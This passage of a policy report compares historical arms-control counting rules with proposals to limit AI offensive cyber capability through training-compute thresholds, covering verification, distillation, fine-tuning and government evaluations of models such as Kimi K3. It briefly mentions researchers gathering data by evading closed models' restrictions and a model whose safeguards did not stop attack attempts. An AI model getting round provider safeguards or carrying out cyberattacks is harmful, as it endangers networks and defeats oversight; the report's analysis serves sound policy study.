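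### Could an agreement use either number?

A base score stays the same across targets only because it is based on worst-case assumptions about all of them. A price is closer to an average, since a buyer considers every target the exploit might open. But the buyer chooses those targets, and an intelligence agency's list would be very different from a list of hospitals and power stations.

Both severity scores and exploit prices are hard to verify. A state cannot let a rival check the score of a secret flaw without giving the flaw away. A price reveals less, but states also develop exploits in their own agencies, where no sale takes place, and a government that controlled a broker could set whatever price it wanted. Even honest valuations can differ widely. In October 2025 Peter Williams, a former manager at the US defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight exploit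 components and selling them to a Russian broker. The US Justice Department put the company's loss at $35 million, while Williams had received about $1.3 million.

Scores are also easy to manipulate. Two competent assessors differed by 0.8 points on the PHP flaws even with no treaty at stake, and a state that wanted to stay below a limit of 9 could argue that its exploit needed unusual conditions. Neither scores nor prices change over time in a useful way. The base score stays the same after every owner has installed the fix, even though the exploit is then worthless, while the price can fall to almost nothing overnight.

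Negotiators could instead limit a state's total spending on exploits, which would at least avoid having to rate each one. The limit would have to cover researchers' salaries and computing as well as purchases. If AI keeps reducing the work an exploit takes, the same budget will pay for more of them each year.

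## How did past agreements count weapons of unequal quality?

A limit on spending would be a crude way to control exploits, but arms agreements have often relied on crude measures. Negotiators limited battleships by weight, although two ships of the same weight can differ greatly in armour and speed. They limited missiles by counting silos, although a silo may hold one warhead or ten. The states that signed knew these measures were inaccurate, and they soon built more of whatever the measures left out.

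### Tons, guns and silos

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. No battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns with a bore of more than 16 inches. Tonnage is a rough guide to fighting power, because a heavier ship can carry more guns and armour. Rivals could also check it roughly, since a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign naval attachés could watch.

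The treaty limited cruisers, the next size down, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit their number. Most cruisers of the First World War had been much smaller. After 1922, all five navies built cruisers of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, because smaller ships would have been at a disadvantage against a rival's. Designers often saved weight on armour to stay under the limit. Fuel did not count towards tonnage, so navies could add it freely. Some Japanese and Italian cruisers still exceeded the limit by a thousand tons or more, and the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect them.

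A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, capped the total tonnage of cruisers and put those with guns above 6.1 inches in a separate category. Japan had used up its allowance in that category, so it built the Mogami class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns on each ship. After leaving the treaties, it replaced those guns with 8-inch ones.

Half a century later, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks led to a similar problem with missiles. The first agreement, SALT I, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles in 1972. A launcher was a silo on land or a tube on a submarine. Satellites could count silos and submarines, but they could not see how many warheads sat under a missile's nose cone. The United States kept 1,054 launchers on land and by 1975 had put the Minuteman III, a missile with three warheads, into 550 of them. The other 504 held missiles with one warhead each, so the total came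 to

550 × 3 + 504 × 1 = 2,154 warheads

The United States had begun deploying missiles with multiple warheads before SALT I, and the Soviet Union followed with missiles that carried as many as ten. Once the agreement kept both sides from adding launchers, adding warheads was the obvious way to add firepower.

### What a bomber counts for

START I, signed in 1991, limited warheads through a rule that counted every missile of a given type as carrying the same number, even if some carried fewer. The treaty also capped each side's total throw-weight, the load its missiles could lift, at 3,600 metric tons (U.S. Department of State, *START Treaty*). A limit on lifting capacity is harder to evade than a limit on launchers, because every extra warhead adds weight.

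START I deliberately undercounted the weapons that bombers could carry. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the treaty counted each bomber with long-range cruise missiles as carrying fewer missiles than it could, and every other bomber as carrying one warhead. An American cruise-missile bomber counted as ten warheads but could carry 20.

New START, signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. For missiles, the treaty counted the re-entry vehicles actually fitted, each of which protects one warhead as it falls through the atmosphere. Every bomber counted as one warhead, although a bomber could carry as many as 16 to 20, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

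The rules can give very different totals for the same weapons. Suppose the United States has 100 missiles, each able to carry ten warheads but loaded with four. It also has 20 bombers, each able to carry 20 cruise missiles, and stores 16 per bomber at the base.

| Way of counting | Missiles | Bombers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | 100 launchers | Not covered | 100 |
| New START | 400 | 20 | 420 |
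| Weapons on missiles or stored at bomber bases | 400 | 320 | 720 |
| START I | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
| The most the force could carry | 1,000 | 400 | 1,400 |

The effect on real forces was smaller but still considerable. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) calculated that the new rule would lower the US count from 2,100 strategic warheads to about 1,650, even if no weapons were removed. The 36 bombers at Russia's Engels base would count as 36 weapons, even if the base held hundreds.

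According to US officials cited by the Federation, the United States had wanted to count the actual number of bomber weapons, but Russia did not want inspectors in its storage bunkers. Counting only loaded weapons would have produced a total of zero, because neither side normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers. The two sides compromised by counting one weapon per bomber, which each could check by counting aircraft. An undercount also seemed less dangerous for bombers than for missiles, because bombers take hours to reach their targets and so are less suited to a surprise attack.

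### Since New START expired

New START expired in February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without a bilateral limit on strategic weapons for the first time in decades. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, an episode of their arms control podcast, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Six months later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that there was no dialogue. Russia had offered to keep the treaty's main limits, but the United States wanted a "better" agreement that included China.

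New START did not count empty warhead places on missiles or warheads in storage, and both now matter more. A Minuteman III has room for three warheads, but the United States has been deploying it with one. START I's rule would have counted most of those empty places. In July, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said the United States had confirmed it was ready to put this reserve to use quickly and to re-equip some of its aircraft for nuclear weapons. He conceded, in remarks carried by Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Гатилов* (2026), that Washington had not announced any increase.

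On 19 November 2026, the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement contained no steps towards limits, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that it set no timetable for the dialogue. China has little reason to accept limits, since it has just over 600 warheads and the other two are believed to have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). The parties already have workable ways of counting warheads, so the obstacle seems to be deciding who should accept limits and at what level.

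### Reading yield from a seismograph

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited yield directly instead of counting ships or silos, but the United States and the Soviet Union had to infer each other's yields from seismic waves. They argued about the results for more than a decade.

Seismologists first work out an explosion's magnitude, m, from the size of the ground motion at stations around the world. They then convert magnitude into yield, Y, with a formula based on past explosions whose yields they know:

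m = a + b log Y

Here Y is in kilotons, log is the logarithm to base 10, and a and b are constants. Solving for the yield gives

Y = 10^((m − a) / b)

Because the magnitude is in the exponent, a small error in it greatly changes the estimated yield. If *b* is 0.75 and the magnitude is too high by 0.3, the estimated yield is too high by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. An equally large error in *a* matters just as much, and the United States used an incorrect value for *a*.

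The Americans had derived their constants from US tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy of P waves, the fast waves that travel through the Earth's interior. The rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is old and cold and transmits them well, so an explosion there produces larger P waves than the same explosion in Nevada. The constants the US government used are classified, but *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) gives published values for both sites.

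| Test site | a | b | Magnitude of a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 3.92 | 0.81 | 5.68 |
| Semipalatinsk | 4.45 | 0.75 | 6.08 |

An analyst who put the Soviet magnitude of 6.08 into the Nevada formula would get a yield of about 467 kilotons, more than three times the limit, for a test that complied with the treaty.

The US government had known about this problem since the 1960s. In 1965 it exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska, where the rock also transmits waves well, and the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons. Yet when the two sides began observing the treaty in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre reported Soviet tests far above the limit. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the Carter administration complained privately, and Moscow rejected the complaint. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates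 needed a correction for geology. It recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested, because it wanted to be sure not to underestimate a Soviet test.

This caution made false accusations more likely. If the true difference between the sites was 0.3 in magnitude, correcting for only half of it left an error of 0.15. With b at 0.75, a 150-kiloton test would then be estimated at about 238 kilotons. Between 1981 and 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

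Some critics thought the correction was too generous. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued in 1984 that the Carter administration had lowered readings of about 300 kilotons to avoid challenging Moscow. The suspicion was understandable, because the correction turned apparent violations into compliance and the administration wanted further limits on testing. But seismologists had independent evidence for the correction from surface waves, which largely bypass the hot rock under Nevada and so provide a check on the P waves. *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves*, a study of Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982, used these waves to recalibrate the formula and found that the seven largest explosions were all close to 150 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also blamed the accusations of Soviet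 violations on a failure to account properly for the differences between the sites.

### Scatter and cheating

Even with the right constants, individual readings varied. US officials described their method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon witness told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore be as large as 300, which was possible but unlikely. A 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below, and two such tests had less than one chance in 1,600 of both being measured that low. A state that wanted to cheat could not know in advance whether a test would be measured too high or too low.

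A state that complied could also expect some readings slightly above the limit, since about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will read higher. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, found that about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests could have estimates above 150 kilotons. The same methods put about as many American tests over the limit. The treaty's drafters had allowed for some of this uncertainty by agreeing to tolerate one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year, which became known as the "whoops" clause.

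Seismologists could reduce the scatter by combining different kinds of wave. If n independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is

F = K^(1/√n)

Combining three methods, each uncertain by a factor of two, lowers the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.5. This reduces only random error. Correcting the constant a required knowing the true yield of at least one explosion at the Soviet site.

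### Measurement at the test site

The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields on site, using a method called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the nuclear device and lower an electrical cable into it. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. The rate at which the cable shortens shows how fast the shock wave is expanding, which technicians use to calculate the yield. The administration put the uncertainty at a factor of 1.3, but only for yields above 50 kilotons and in familiar rock. An error of one metre in the distance between the device and the cable could shift the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

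In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure a nuclear test at the host country's site. At the test in Nevada, CORRTEX gave readings of about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty's limit. Soviet seismologists got 140 kilotons using distant monitoring, which Washington considered inadequate. The Soviet news agency TASS reported this under the headline "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'". Both figures were consistent with compliance, because CORRTEX had an uncertainty factor of 1.3 and could measure a 140-kiloton explosion as anything from 108 to 182 kilotons.

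On-site measurement helped because it gave a yield that did not depend on the disputed seismic formula, so scientists could use it to calibrate that formula. The two governments had also exchanged data on past tests. In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped the charge of "likely" violations and wrote only that past evidence suggested some tests had exceeded the limit. That September the Senate agreed unanimously to ratify the treaty, with new verification protocols.

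Van der Vink and Paine doubt that CORRTEX was technically necessary. A station in Norway had recorded four recent explosions whose yields were published in a Soviet journal, and the seismic estimates were all within 30 per cent of the published figures, which matched the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX. They argue that officials who opposed a complete test ban preferred CORRTEX because it cannot detect secret tests, and so would not help verify such a ban. If they are right, on-site measurement settled the dispute partly because it satisfied people who would have rejected the seismic evidence however accurate it was.

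The correction for geology is the closest nuclear equivalent to a target-dependent effect, because the reading depended on where the test took place. But each test site needed only one number, since its rock stayed the same from one test to the next. A similar correction for cyber tools would differ for every network and change whenever an administrator installed an update.

### Thresholds for exports

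States also use measurable limits to decide which technologies they will sell. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven industrial democracies set up in 1987, is strictest about missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Five hundred kilograms was a rough estimate of the weight of a simple nuclear warhead. Sellers built right up to this limit, as navies had with theirs. Russia advertised an export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 480 kilograms.

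A missile with a lighter payload flies farther, so exporters are supposed to consider every combination of range and payload it could achieve, not just the advertised one. Large surveillance drones fell under the same limits although they are poor substitutes for ballistic missiles, and in 2020 the United States decided to treat the slower ones more leniently. The limits have lasted almost four decades because the weight of a simple warhead and the distances between cities have not changed much.

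Limits on computers went out of date much faster. In 1996 American companies needed a licence to sell a computer to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia if it exceeded 7 billion theoretical operations per second. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer as so powerful that the US government classed it as a weapon. By 2002 the government had raised the limit to 190 billion, about 27 times as high. Without the increase, the controls would have covered ordinary office equipment. In 2006 the government also replaced the unit of measurement.

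In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of AI chips that reached both of two limits. The first was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The second was a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits, with a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. Nvidia then sold China the A800, which was just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second.

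A year later, the government dropped the data-exchange test and added lower speed limits that also accounted for a chip's size. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368, just below one of the new limits, 2,400. The H20 was slow at arithmetic but had very fast memory, which made it good at running trained AI models. Officials restricted it in April 2025 and relented within months. That December, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which scores about 15,800. The government revised the measure because companies designed around it, and then made exceptions for political reasons.

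### When a crude measure was good enough

The measures that lasted were less accurate than some alternatives. Launchers were a poor guide to destructive power, but each side could see them by satellite, and a state could cheat only by secretly digging a silo or building a submarine. Counting each bomber as one warhead was plainly wrong, but both sides knew how wrong and could adjust their own estimates. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that START I had also given the United States years of information on what Russian bombers could carry.

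Agreements were also easier to reach because many limits restricted the parties little at first. During the negotiations over the test ban, the head of the US arms control agency recommended a limit of 75 kilotons. President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Henry Kissinger raised it to 150 before the Soviets could answer, because the secretary of defence insisted. Seismologists could have monitored any of the three. The treaty's limit did not take effect for almost two years, and in that time the United States tested new warheads at two to seven times the permitted yield. A cyber agreement with similarly loose limits might be as easy to sign, but it would reduce the danger less than a strict one.

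### Could cyber arms control develop in the same way?

The National Interest's *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* (2018) argues that nuclear arms control once looked as hopeless as cyber arms control. In 1946, American officials thought that preventing cheating would require an international authority over the world's uranium. In 1958, American and Soviet scientists proposed a more practical system of seismic sensors that would alert inspectors to suspicious events. The sensors could not yet detect small underground explosions well enough, so the 1963 treaty banned only tests in the air, in space and under water, where the parties could detect them. Better seismographs and exchanges of data made later limits on underground testing possible. Early reconnaissance satellites also produced blurred, nearly useless pictures. On this view, states could begin with whatever they can check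 in cyberspace and extend the agreement as their methods improve.

The history supports the argument against giving up early, but it applies only partly to cyber weapons. Seismologists were improving their measurement of yield, which every underground explosion has, and the explosion shakes the ground whether or not the state that set it off cooperates. A cyber weapon has no single yield to measure, and testing one in a closed laboratory sends out no such signal.

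In *Towards a Cyber Weapons Assessment Model*, Reinhold and Reuter look for features that an inspector could assess before anyone uses a tool. They draw on export controls, under which officials compare a product's technical details with agreed limits. Their signs of a cyber weapon include a modular design, code written for a particular target, and special testing facilities. These features could help distinguish a military tool from ordinary criminal software, but they do not measure a tool's strength. Reinhold and Reuter also note that the owner of a modular tool can combine an existing payload with a new exploit.

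Export controls on cyber tools have had the same difficulty. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their controls on arms and sensitive technology, added "intrusion software" to its list. The definition covers software that evades detection or protective measures in order to extract data, alter it, or make a program carry out outside instructions. It sets no numerical threshold like the 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms used for missiles, so a minor tool and a very dangerous one both qualify. Security researchers complained that the definition covered tools they needed for defence, and in 2017 the members added exemptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks.

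Supporters of a cyber agreement can point out that SALT I limited launchers instead of measuring warheads, because every missile needed a launcher and satellites could see launchers. A cyber agreement could likewise limit something attackers need to make or use their tools, rather than the tools themselves, or restrict what they may attack. A state can easily hide a team of human hackers, but developers of the most capable AI models need many thousands of specialised chips and enough electricity to run them. A limit on training compute would therefore at least apply to something large, expensive and hard to hide, as the limits on battleships and silos did.

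## Can training compute stand in for offensive cyber capability?

Training compute appeals to negotiators because they can estimate it from a model's planned size and amount of training data, before there is a model to test. Only a few companies can make the chips needed for training. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the United States and China's combined share of the computing power behind the leading AI systems at about 90 per cent, so an agreement between them would cover most of it. Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable in general. For an agreement on cyber weapons, though, training compute would be a useful measure only if models trained with more of it were also better at cyber attacks.

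### Counting the operations

To process one token, a computer performs about one multiplication and one addition for each of the model's parameters. During training it must also work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about

C = 6 × N × D

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so the calculation runs:

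C = 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Counting all 671 billion parameters would make the estimate of training compute 18 times too high, so an agreement would have to specify which parameters count.

An inspector who distrusts the developer's figures can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) does this for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at half their theoretical speed. The chips would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. At that rate, training DeepSeek-V3 would have taken more than six years.

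These figures assume 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast as 16-bit ones. An operation, unlike a ton of TNT, is therefore not a fixed unit. To account for this, Scher and colleagues would have developers count either the operations performed or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher.

### Thresholds in law and in a draft treaty

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Neither law prohibits training a model above its threshold.

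A draft treaty published by Scher and colleagues in November 2025 would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its code and give supervised access to its data, then get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building AI that far surpasses humans, and their aim is to prevent such AI rather than to limit cyber weapons.

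A separate limit of 10^23 would apply to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. Many of these were open-weight, so a treaty could not stop people from using them, but it might prevent large improvements to them.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it | DeepSeek-V3's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, monitoring | 10^22 | Approval and inspection | 330 times the threshold |
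| Draft treaty, further training | 10^23 | Ban | Not applicable to its original training |
| Draft treaty, new training | 10^24 | Ban | 3.3 times the threshold |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Testing and reporting | A third of the threshold |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Published safety plans, incident reports | A thirtieth of the threshold |

So a developer who repeated DeepSeek-V3's training would break the treaty while staying far below both legal thresholds. The rules have different purposes, which explains some of the gap. But nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and Scher and colleagues call their thresholds guesses. They cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's 150-kiloton limit as a precedent. That limit was also partly arbitrary, but both governments knew what a 150-kiloton warhead would do.

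Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a trained model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore limit training compute, which they call "an available proxy". They set the threshold for their ban below the level at which they expected models to be dangerous, because better training methods could produce more capable models with the same compute.

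### Could a rival check?

Verification would start with the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres, because chips pass through a narrow supply chain. Inspectors could count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to make sure none leave. Future chips might also show their location by how quickly they respond to servers around the world, although an owner who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the response.

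The inspectors would then need to know what the chips were doing. A data centre could keep a log of its work, and inspectors could repeat parts of that work at a site both sides trust. If the log accounted for enough of the chips' time, too little would remain for a banned training run.

A low threshold makes this accounting very demanding. On the assumptions Scher and colleagues use for the H100, 10^24 operations take about 11,700 chip-days. To rule out a run of that size, a data centre with 5,000 chips would have to account for 92 per cent of its 150,000 chip-days in a month, or more than 99 per cent of its chip-days in a year.

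Scher and Thiergart also suggest physically restricting the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange gradients, the calculated adjustments to its parameters, which take up far more data than the text going in and out of a finished model. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The groups could still serve users, but they could not efficiently train a large model together. This would work well for a limit of 10^26, which a single group of H100s would need 25 years to reach, but badly for a limit of 10^24, which the same group could reach in three months.

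Distributed training, in which chips at several sites work on one model, makes cheating easier. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state breaking an agreement would spread the work over many small sites, so inspectors might have to watch even fairly small data centres. The table combines the draft treaty's assumptions about speed with its judgements of how hard data centres of different sizes are to find.

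| H100 chips at one site | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | How hard the site is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Possibly quite difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Largest cluster allowed without monitoring |

Large sites would be less efficient than this, but the pattern would hold. A state could hide a site of 1,000 chips much more easily than one of 100,000, and still break the limit in two weeks. It could also link 60 unmonitored clusters of 16 chips, which would cost about $30 million at 2025 prices. If the clusters could exchange data without delay, they would reach the limit in about 12 days. The treaty would prohibit such links and, to make them less useful, cap connection speeds and the memory of unmonitored clusters.

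Scher and Thiergart conclude that checking for large training runs looks difficult and that many of the techniques need years of development. They expect interviews and whistleblowers to help, as both have with other weapons. Compute is still easier to check than an exploit, because counting chips does not reveal a software flaw.

### Does more compute make a better attacker?

No published study appears to regress offensive cyber scores on training compute. Such a study would be hard to do because developers of the leading closed models rarely publish how much compute they used.

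The closest evidence concerns software tasks in general. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared models of different sizes within two open-weight families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each developer had used much the same methods for every size, so models within a family differed mainly in compute. Plotting time horizon against training compute, both on logarithmic scales, gave a roughly straight line for each family, with similar slopes. A single shared slope accounted for about 91 per cent of the variation.

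The 91 per cent figure describes how well compute predicts differences within a model family, because Whitfill and colleagues gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level before fitting the slope. Negotiators comparing an American model with a Chinese one would need to predict differences between families, so the figure is less useful to them than it looks. Whitfill and colleagues also inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores, and the lines levelled off slightly for the largest models.

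Their equation makes the difficulty plain:

log Y = α + γ log A + γ log C

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the efficiency of the training methods, and α and γ are constants. Doubling A has the same effect as doubling C, but inspectors who count chips can see only C.

*DefenderBench* (2025), which tests models on cybersecurity tasks, reports scores of 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 58.9 for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini and 47.5 for the still smaller GPT-4.1 nano. Within that family, larger models scored higher. But Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, outscored all three with 71.8. The tests include defensive work and the models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence of what today's attackers can do.

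### Better methods

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Whitfill and colleagues put the rate at about 3.5. At the lower rate, the compute needed to match a model after t years is

C(t) = C(0) / 3^t

The compute needed to train a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3 falls from 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to below the draft treaty's ban threshold in about 13 months. After a little over five years, it falls below the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP, and nobody would have to report the training.

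The average rate also hides sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. Because of such advances, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods. They think inspectors could watch the few thousand or tens of thousands of people able to do it. But research can happen on a whiteboard, which is much harder to monitor than a data centre, so restricting it loses some of the ease of monitoring that made compute an attractive measure.

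### Training for one purpose

All these estimates concern general ability. A developer can also train a finished model further on attack tasks, which takes far less compute than building the model.

*Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) reports that further training of three open-weight Qwen models, with 27 to 122 billion parameters, raised their success rates by an average of 23.76 per cent on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models must reproduce known flaws in real software. The gain was 10.49 per cent in capture-the-flag exercises, where the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The 27-billion-parameter model solved 63.24 per cent of CyberGym and ranked tenth on the benchmark's public leaderboard on 1 September 2026.

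The training data consisted of 164,269 recorded attempts at coding and security tasks, which the team had checked by running them. If these averaged 50,000 tokens each, one pass through them with the smallest model would take

C = 6 × (27 × 10^9) × (8.2 × 10^9) ≈ 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP

That is about an eighth of the draft treaty's monitoring threshold, and 16 H100s could do that much computation in a day. The real average may differ, but it would have to exceed 370,000 tokens for one pass to reach the threshold.

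Developers save versions of a model, known as checkpoints, as they train it. In this case, an inspector who relied on total training compute would see almost no difference between the checkpoints from before and after the further training. If the 27-billion-parameter model's original training had used 30 trillion tokens, or about 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the further training would raise the total by less than 0.03 per cent.

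Attackers can also keep improving a model themselves with little compute. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that attackers can usually tell whether an attack worked, so they can try many variations, keep the successful ones and improve the agent.

Some gains in capability require no additional training. According to *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), a good harness raises a model's scores more than moving to the next model generation does. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* shows that performance also rises steadily with inference compute.

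### Learning from a stronger model

Li and colleagues got much of their training data from stronger closed models, partly by evading the providers' restrictions. Training a model on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation. The weaker model learns from worked solutions that it could not have produced, and its developer avoids the cost of discovering them.

Distillation makes it unclear which compute to count. Suppose a company uses 10^26 FLOP to train a model that becomes good at finding flaws. Someone else collects its solutions and uses 10^21 FLOP to train a student model on them. If the treaty counts only the student's own further training, the student appears to have needed very little compute. Adding the stronger model's compute would rate every student of that model at about 10^26 FLOP, even one that learned only to write polite emails.

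Negotiators could choose a figure in between, such as the compute used to generate the solutions. That would be consistent, but it would measure how much text the stronger model wrote, and a model may learn more from a few thousand good solutions than from a million poor ones. A developer could also buy the solutions from someone else and not disclose their source.

Distillation weakens the link between compute and capability but does not remove it. A small student model may not be able to learn everything a large one does, and Li and colleagues found that some kinds of data from closed models were not worth training on because they were too inconsistent or too expensive to clean.

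### How far behind are open-weight models?

If leading developers kept their models to themselves, monitoring under a treaty might only need to cover a handful of companies. That would work only until open-weight models caught up. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far they lag behind closed models by testing both on the same tasks and comparing the release dates of models with similar results. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

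The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, the easiest solvable by a technically minded beginner and the hardest needing ten years' experience. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. The upper figure comes from cyber ranges. On a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

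AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it used fewer ranges than short tasks. It may also have overestimated the lag slightly, since it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models. But the headline figure applies to the strongest open-weight model. On the same network, another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models of its time. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, using its own 291 tasks, estimated a similar average lag of 5.7 months.

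The lag in months between closed and open-weight models is not enough to work out how much less compute the open-weight developers used. If general methods improve threefold each year, they reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 1.4 in four months and 1.9 in seven. If open-weight developers caught up with much less than half the compute, specialised training or distillation probably explains the rest of the reduction. Nobody outside the companies can determine whether this happened without compute figures for the closed models.

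### The case of Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights by the end of the month. A week later, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026).

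In the tests Woodward and Rogoyski describe, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. The testers also asked the models to develop exploits for 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs a website's code. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the overall scores on this test.

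| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US models | Kimi K3 as a share of the US figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 | 60% |
| Score for exploiting the V8 flaws | 32.2% | 76.2% | 42% |
| Complete attacks on the network, out of 10 | 1 | 6 or 7 | About 15% |
| V8 flaws used to run any code the attacker chose, out of 41 | 0 | 20 | 0% |

Kimi K3 was therefore more than half as capable as its rivals or not capable at all, depending on the measure, so no single compute figure could match all four ratios.

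The comparison also somewhat overstates what ordinary users could do with the US models, because the testers had switched off those models' external safeguards. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The V8 score has a wide margin of error because it rests on only 41 flaws. Still, one complete attack in ten matters, because an attacker can try again and anyone would soon be able to download the model.

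Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the new model matched an Anthropic model from June on three harder ranges, although neither completed the hardest. The lag had stayed about the same while both sides improved. If Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro from K3, as the version number suggests, this is another large gain within one model, but the amount of compute it took is not public.

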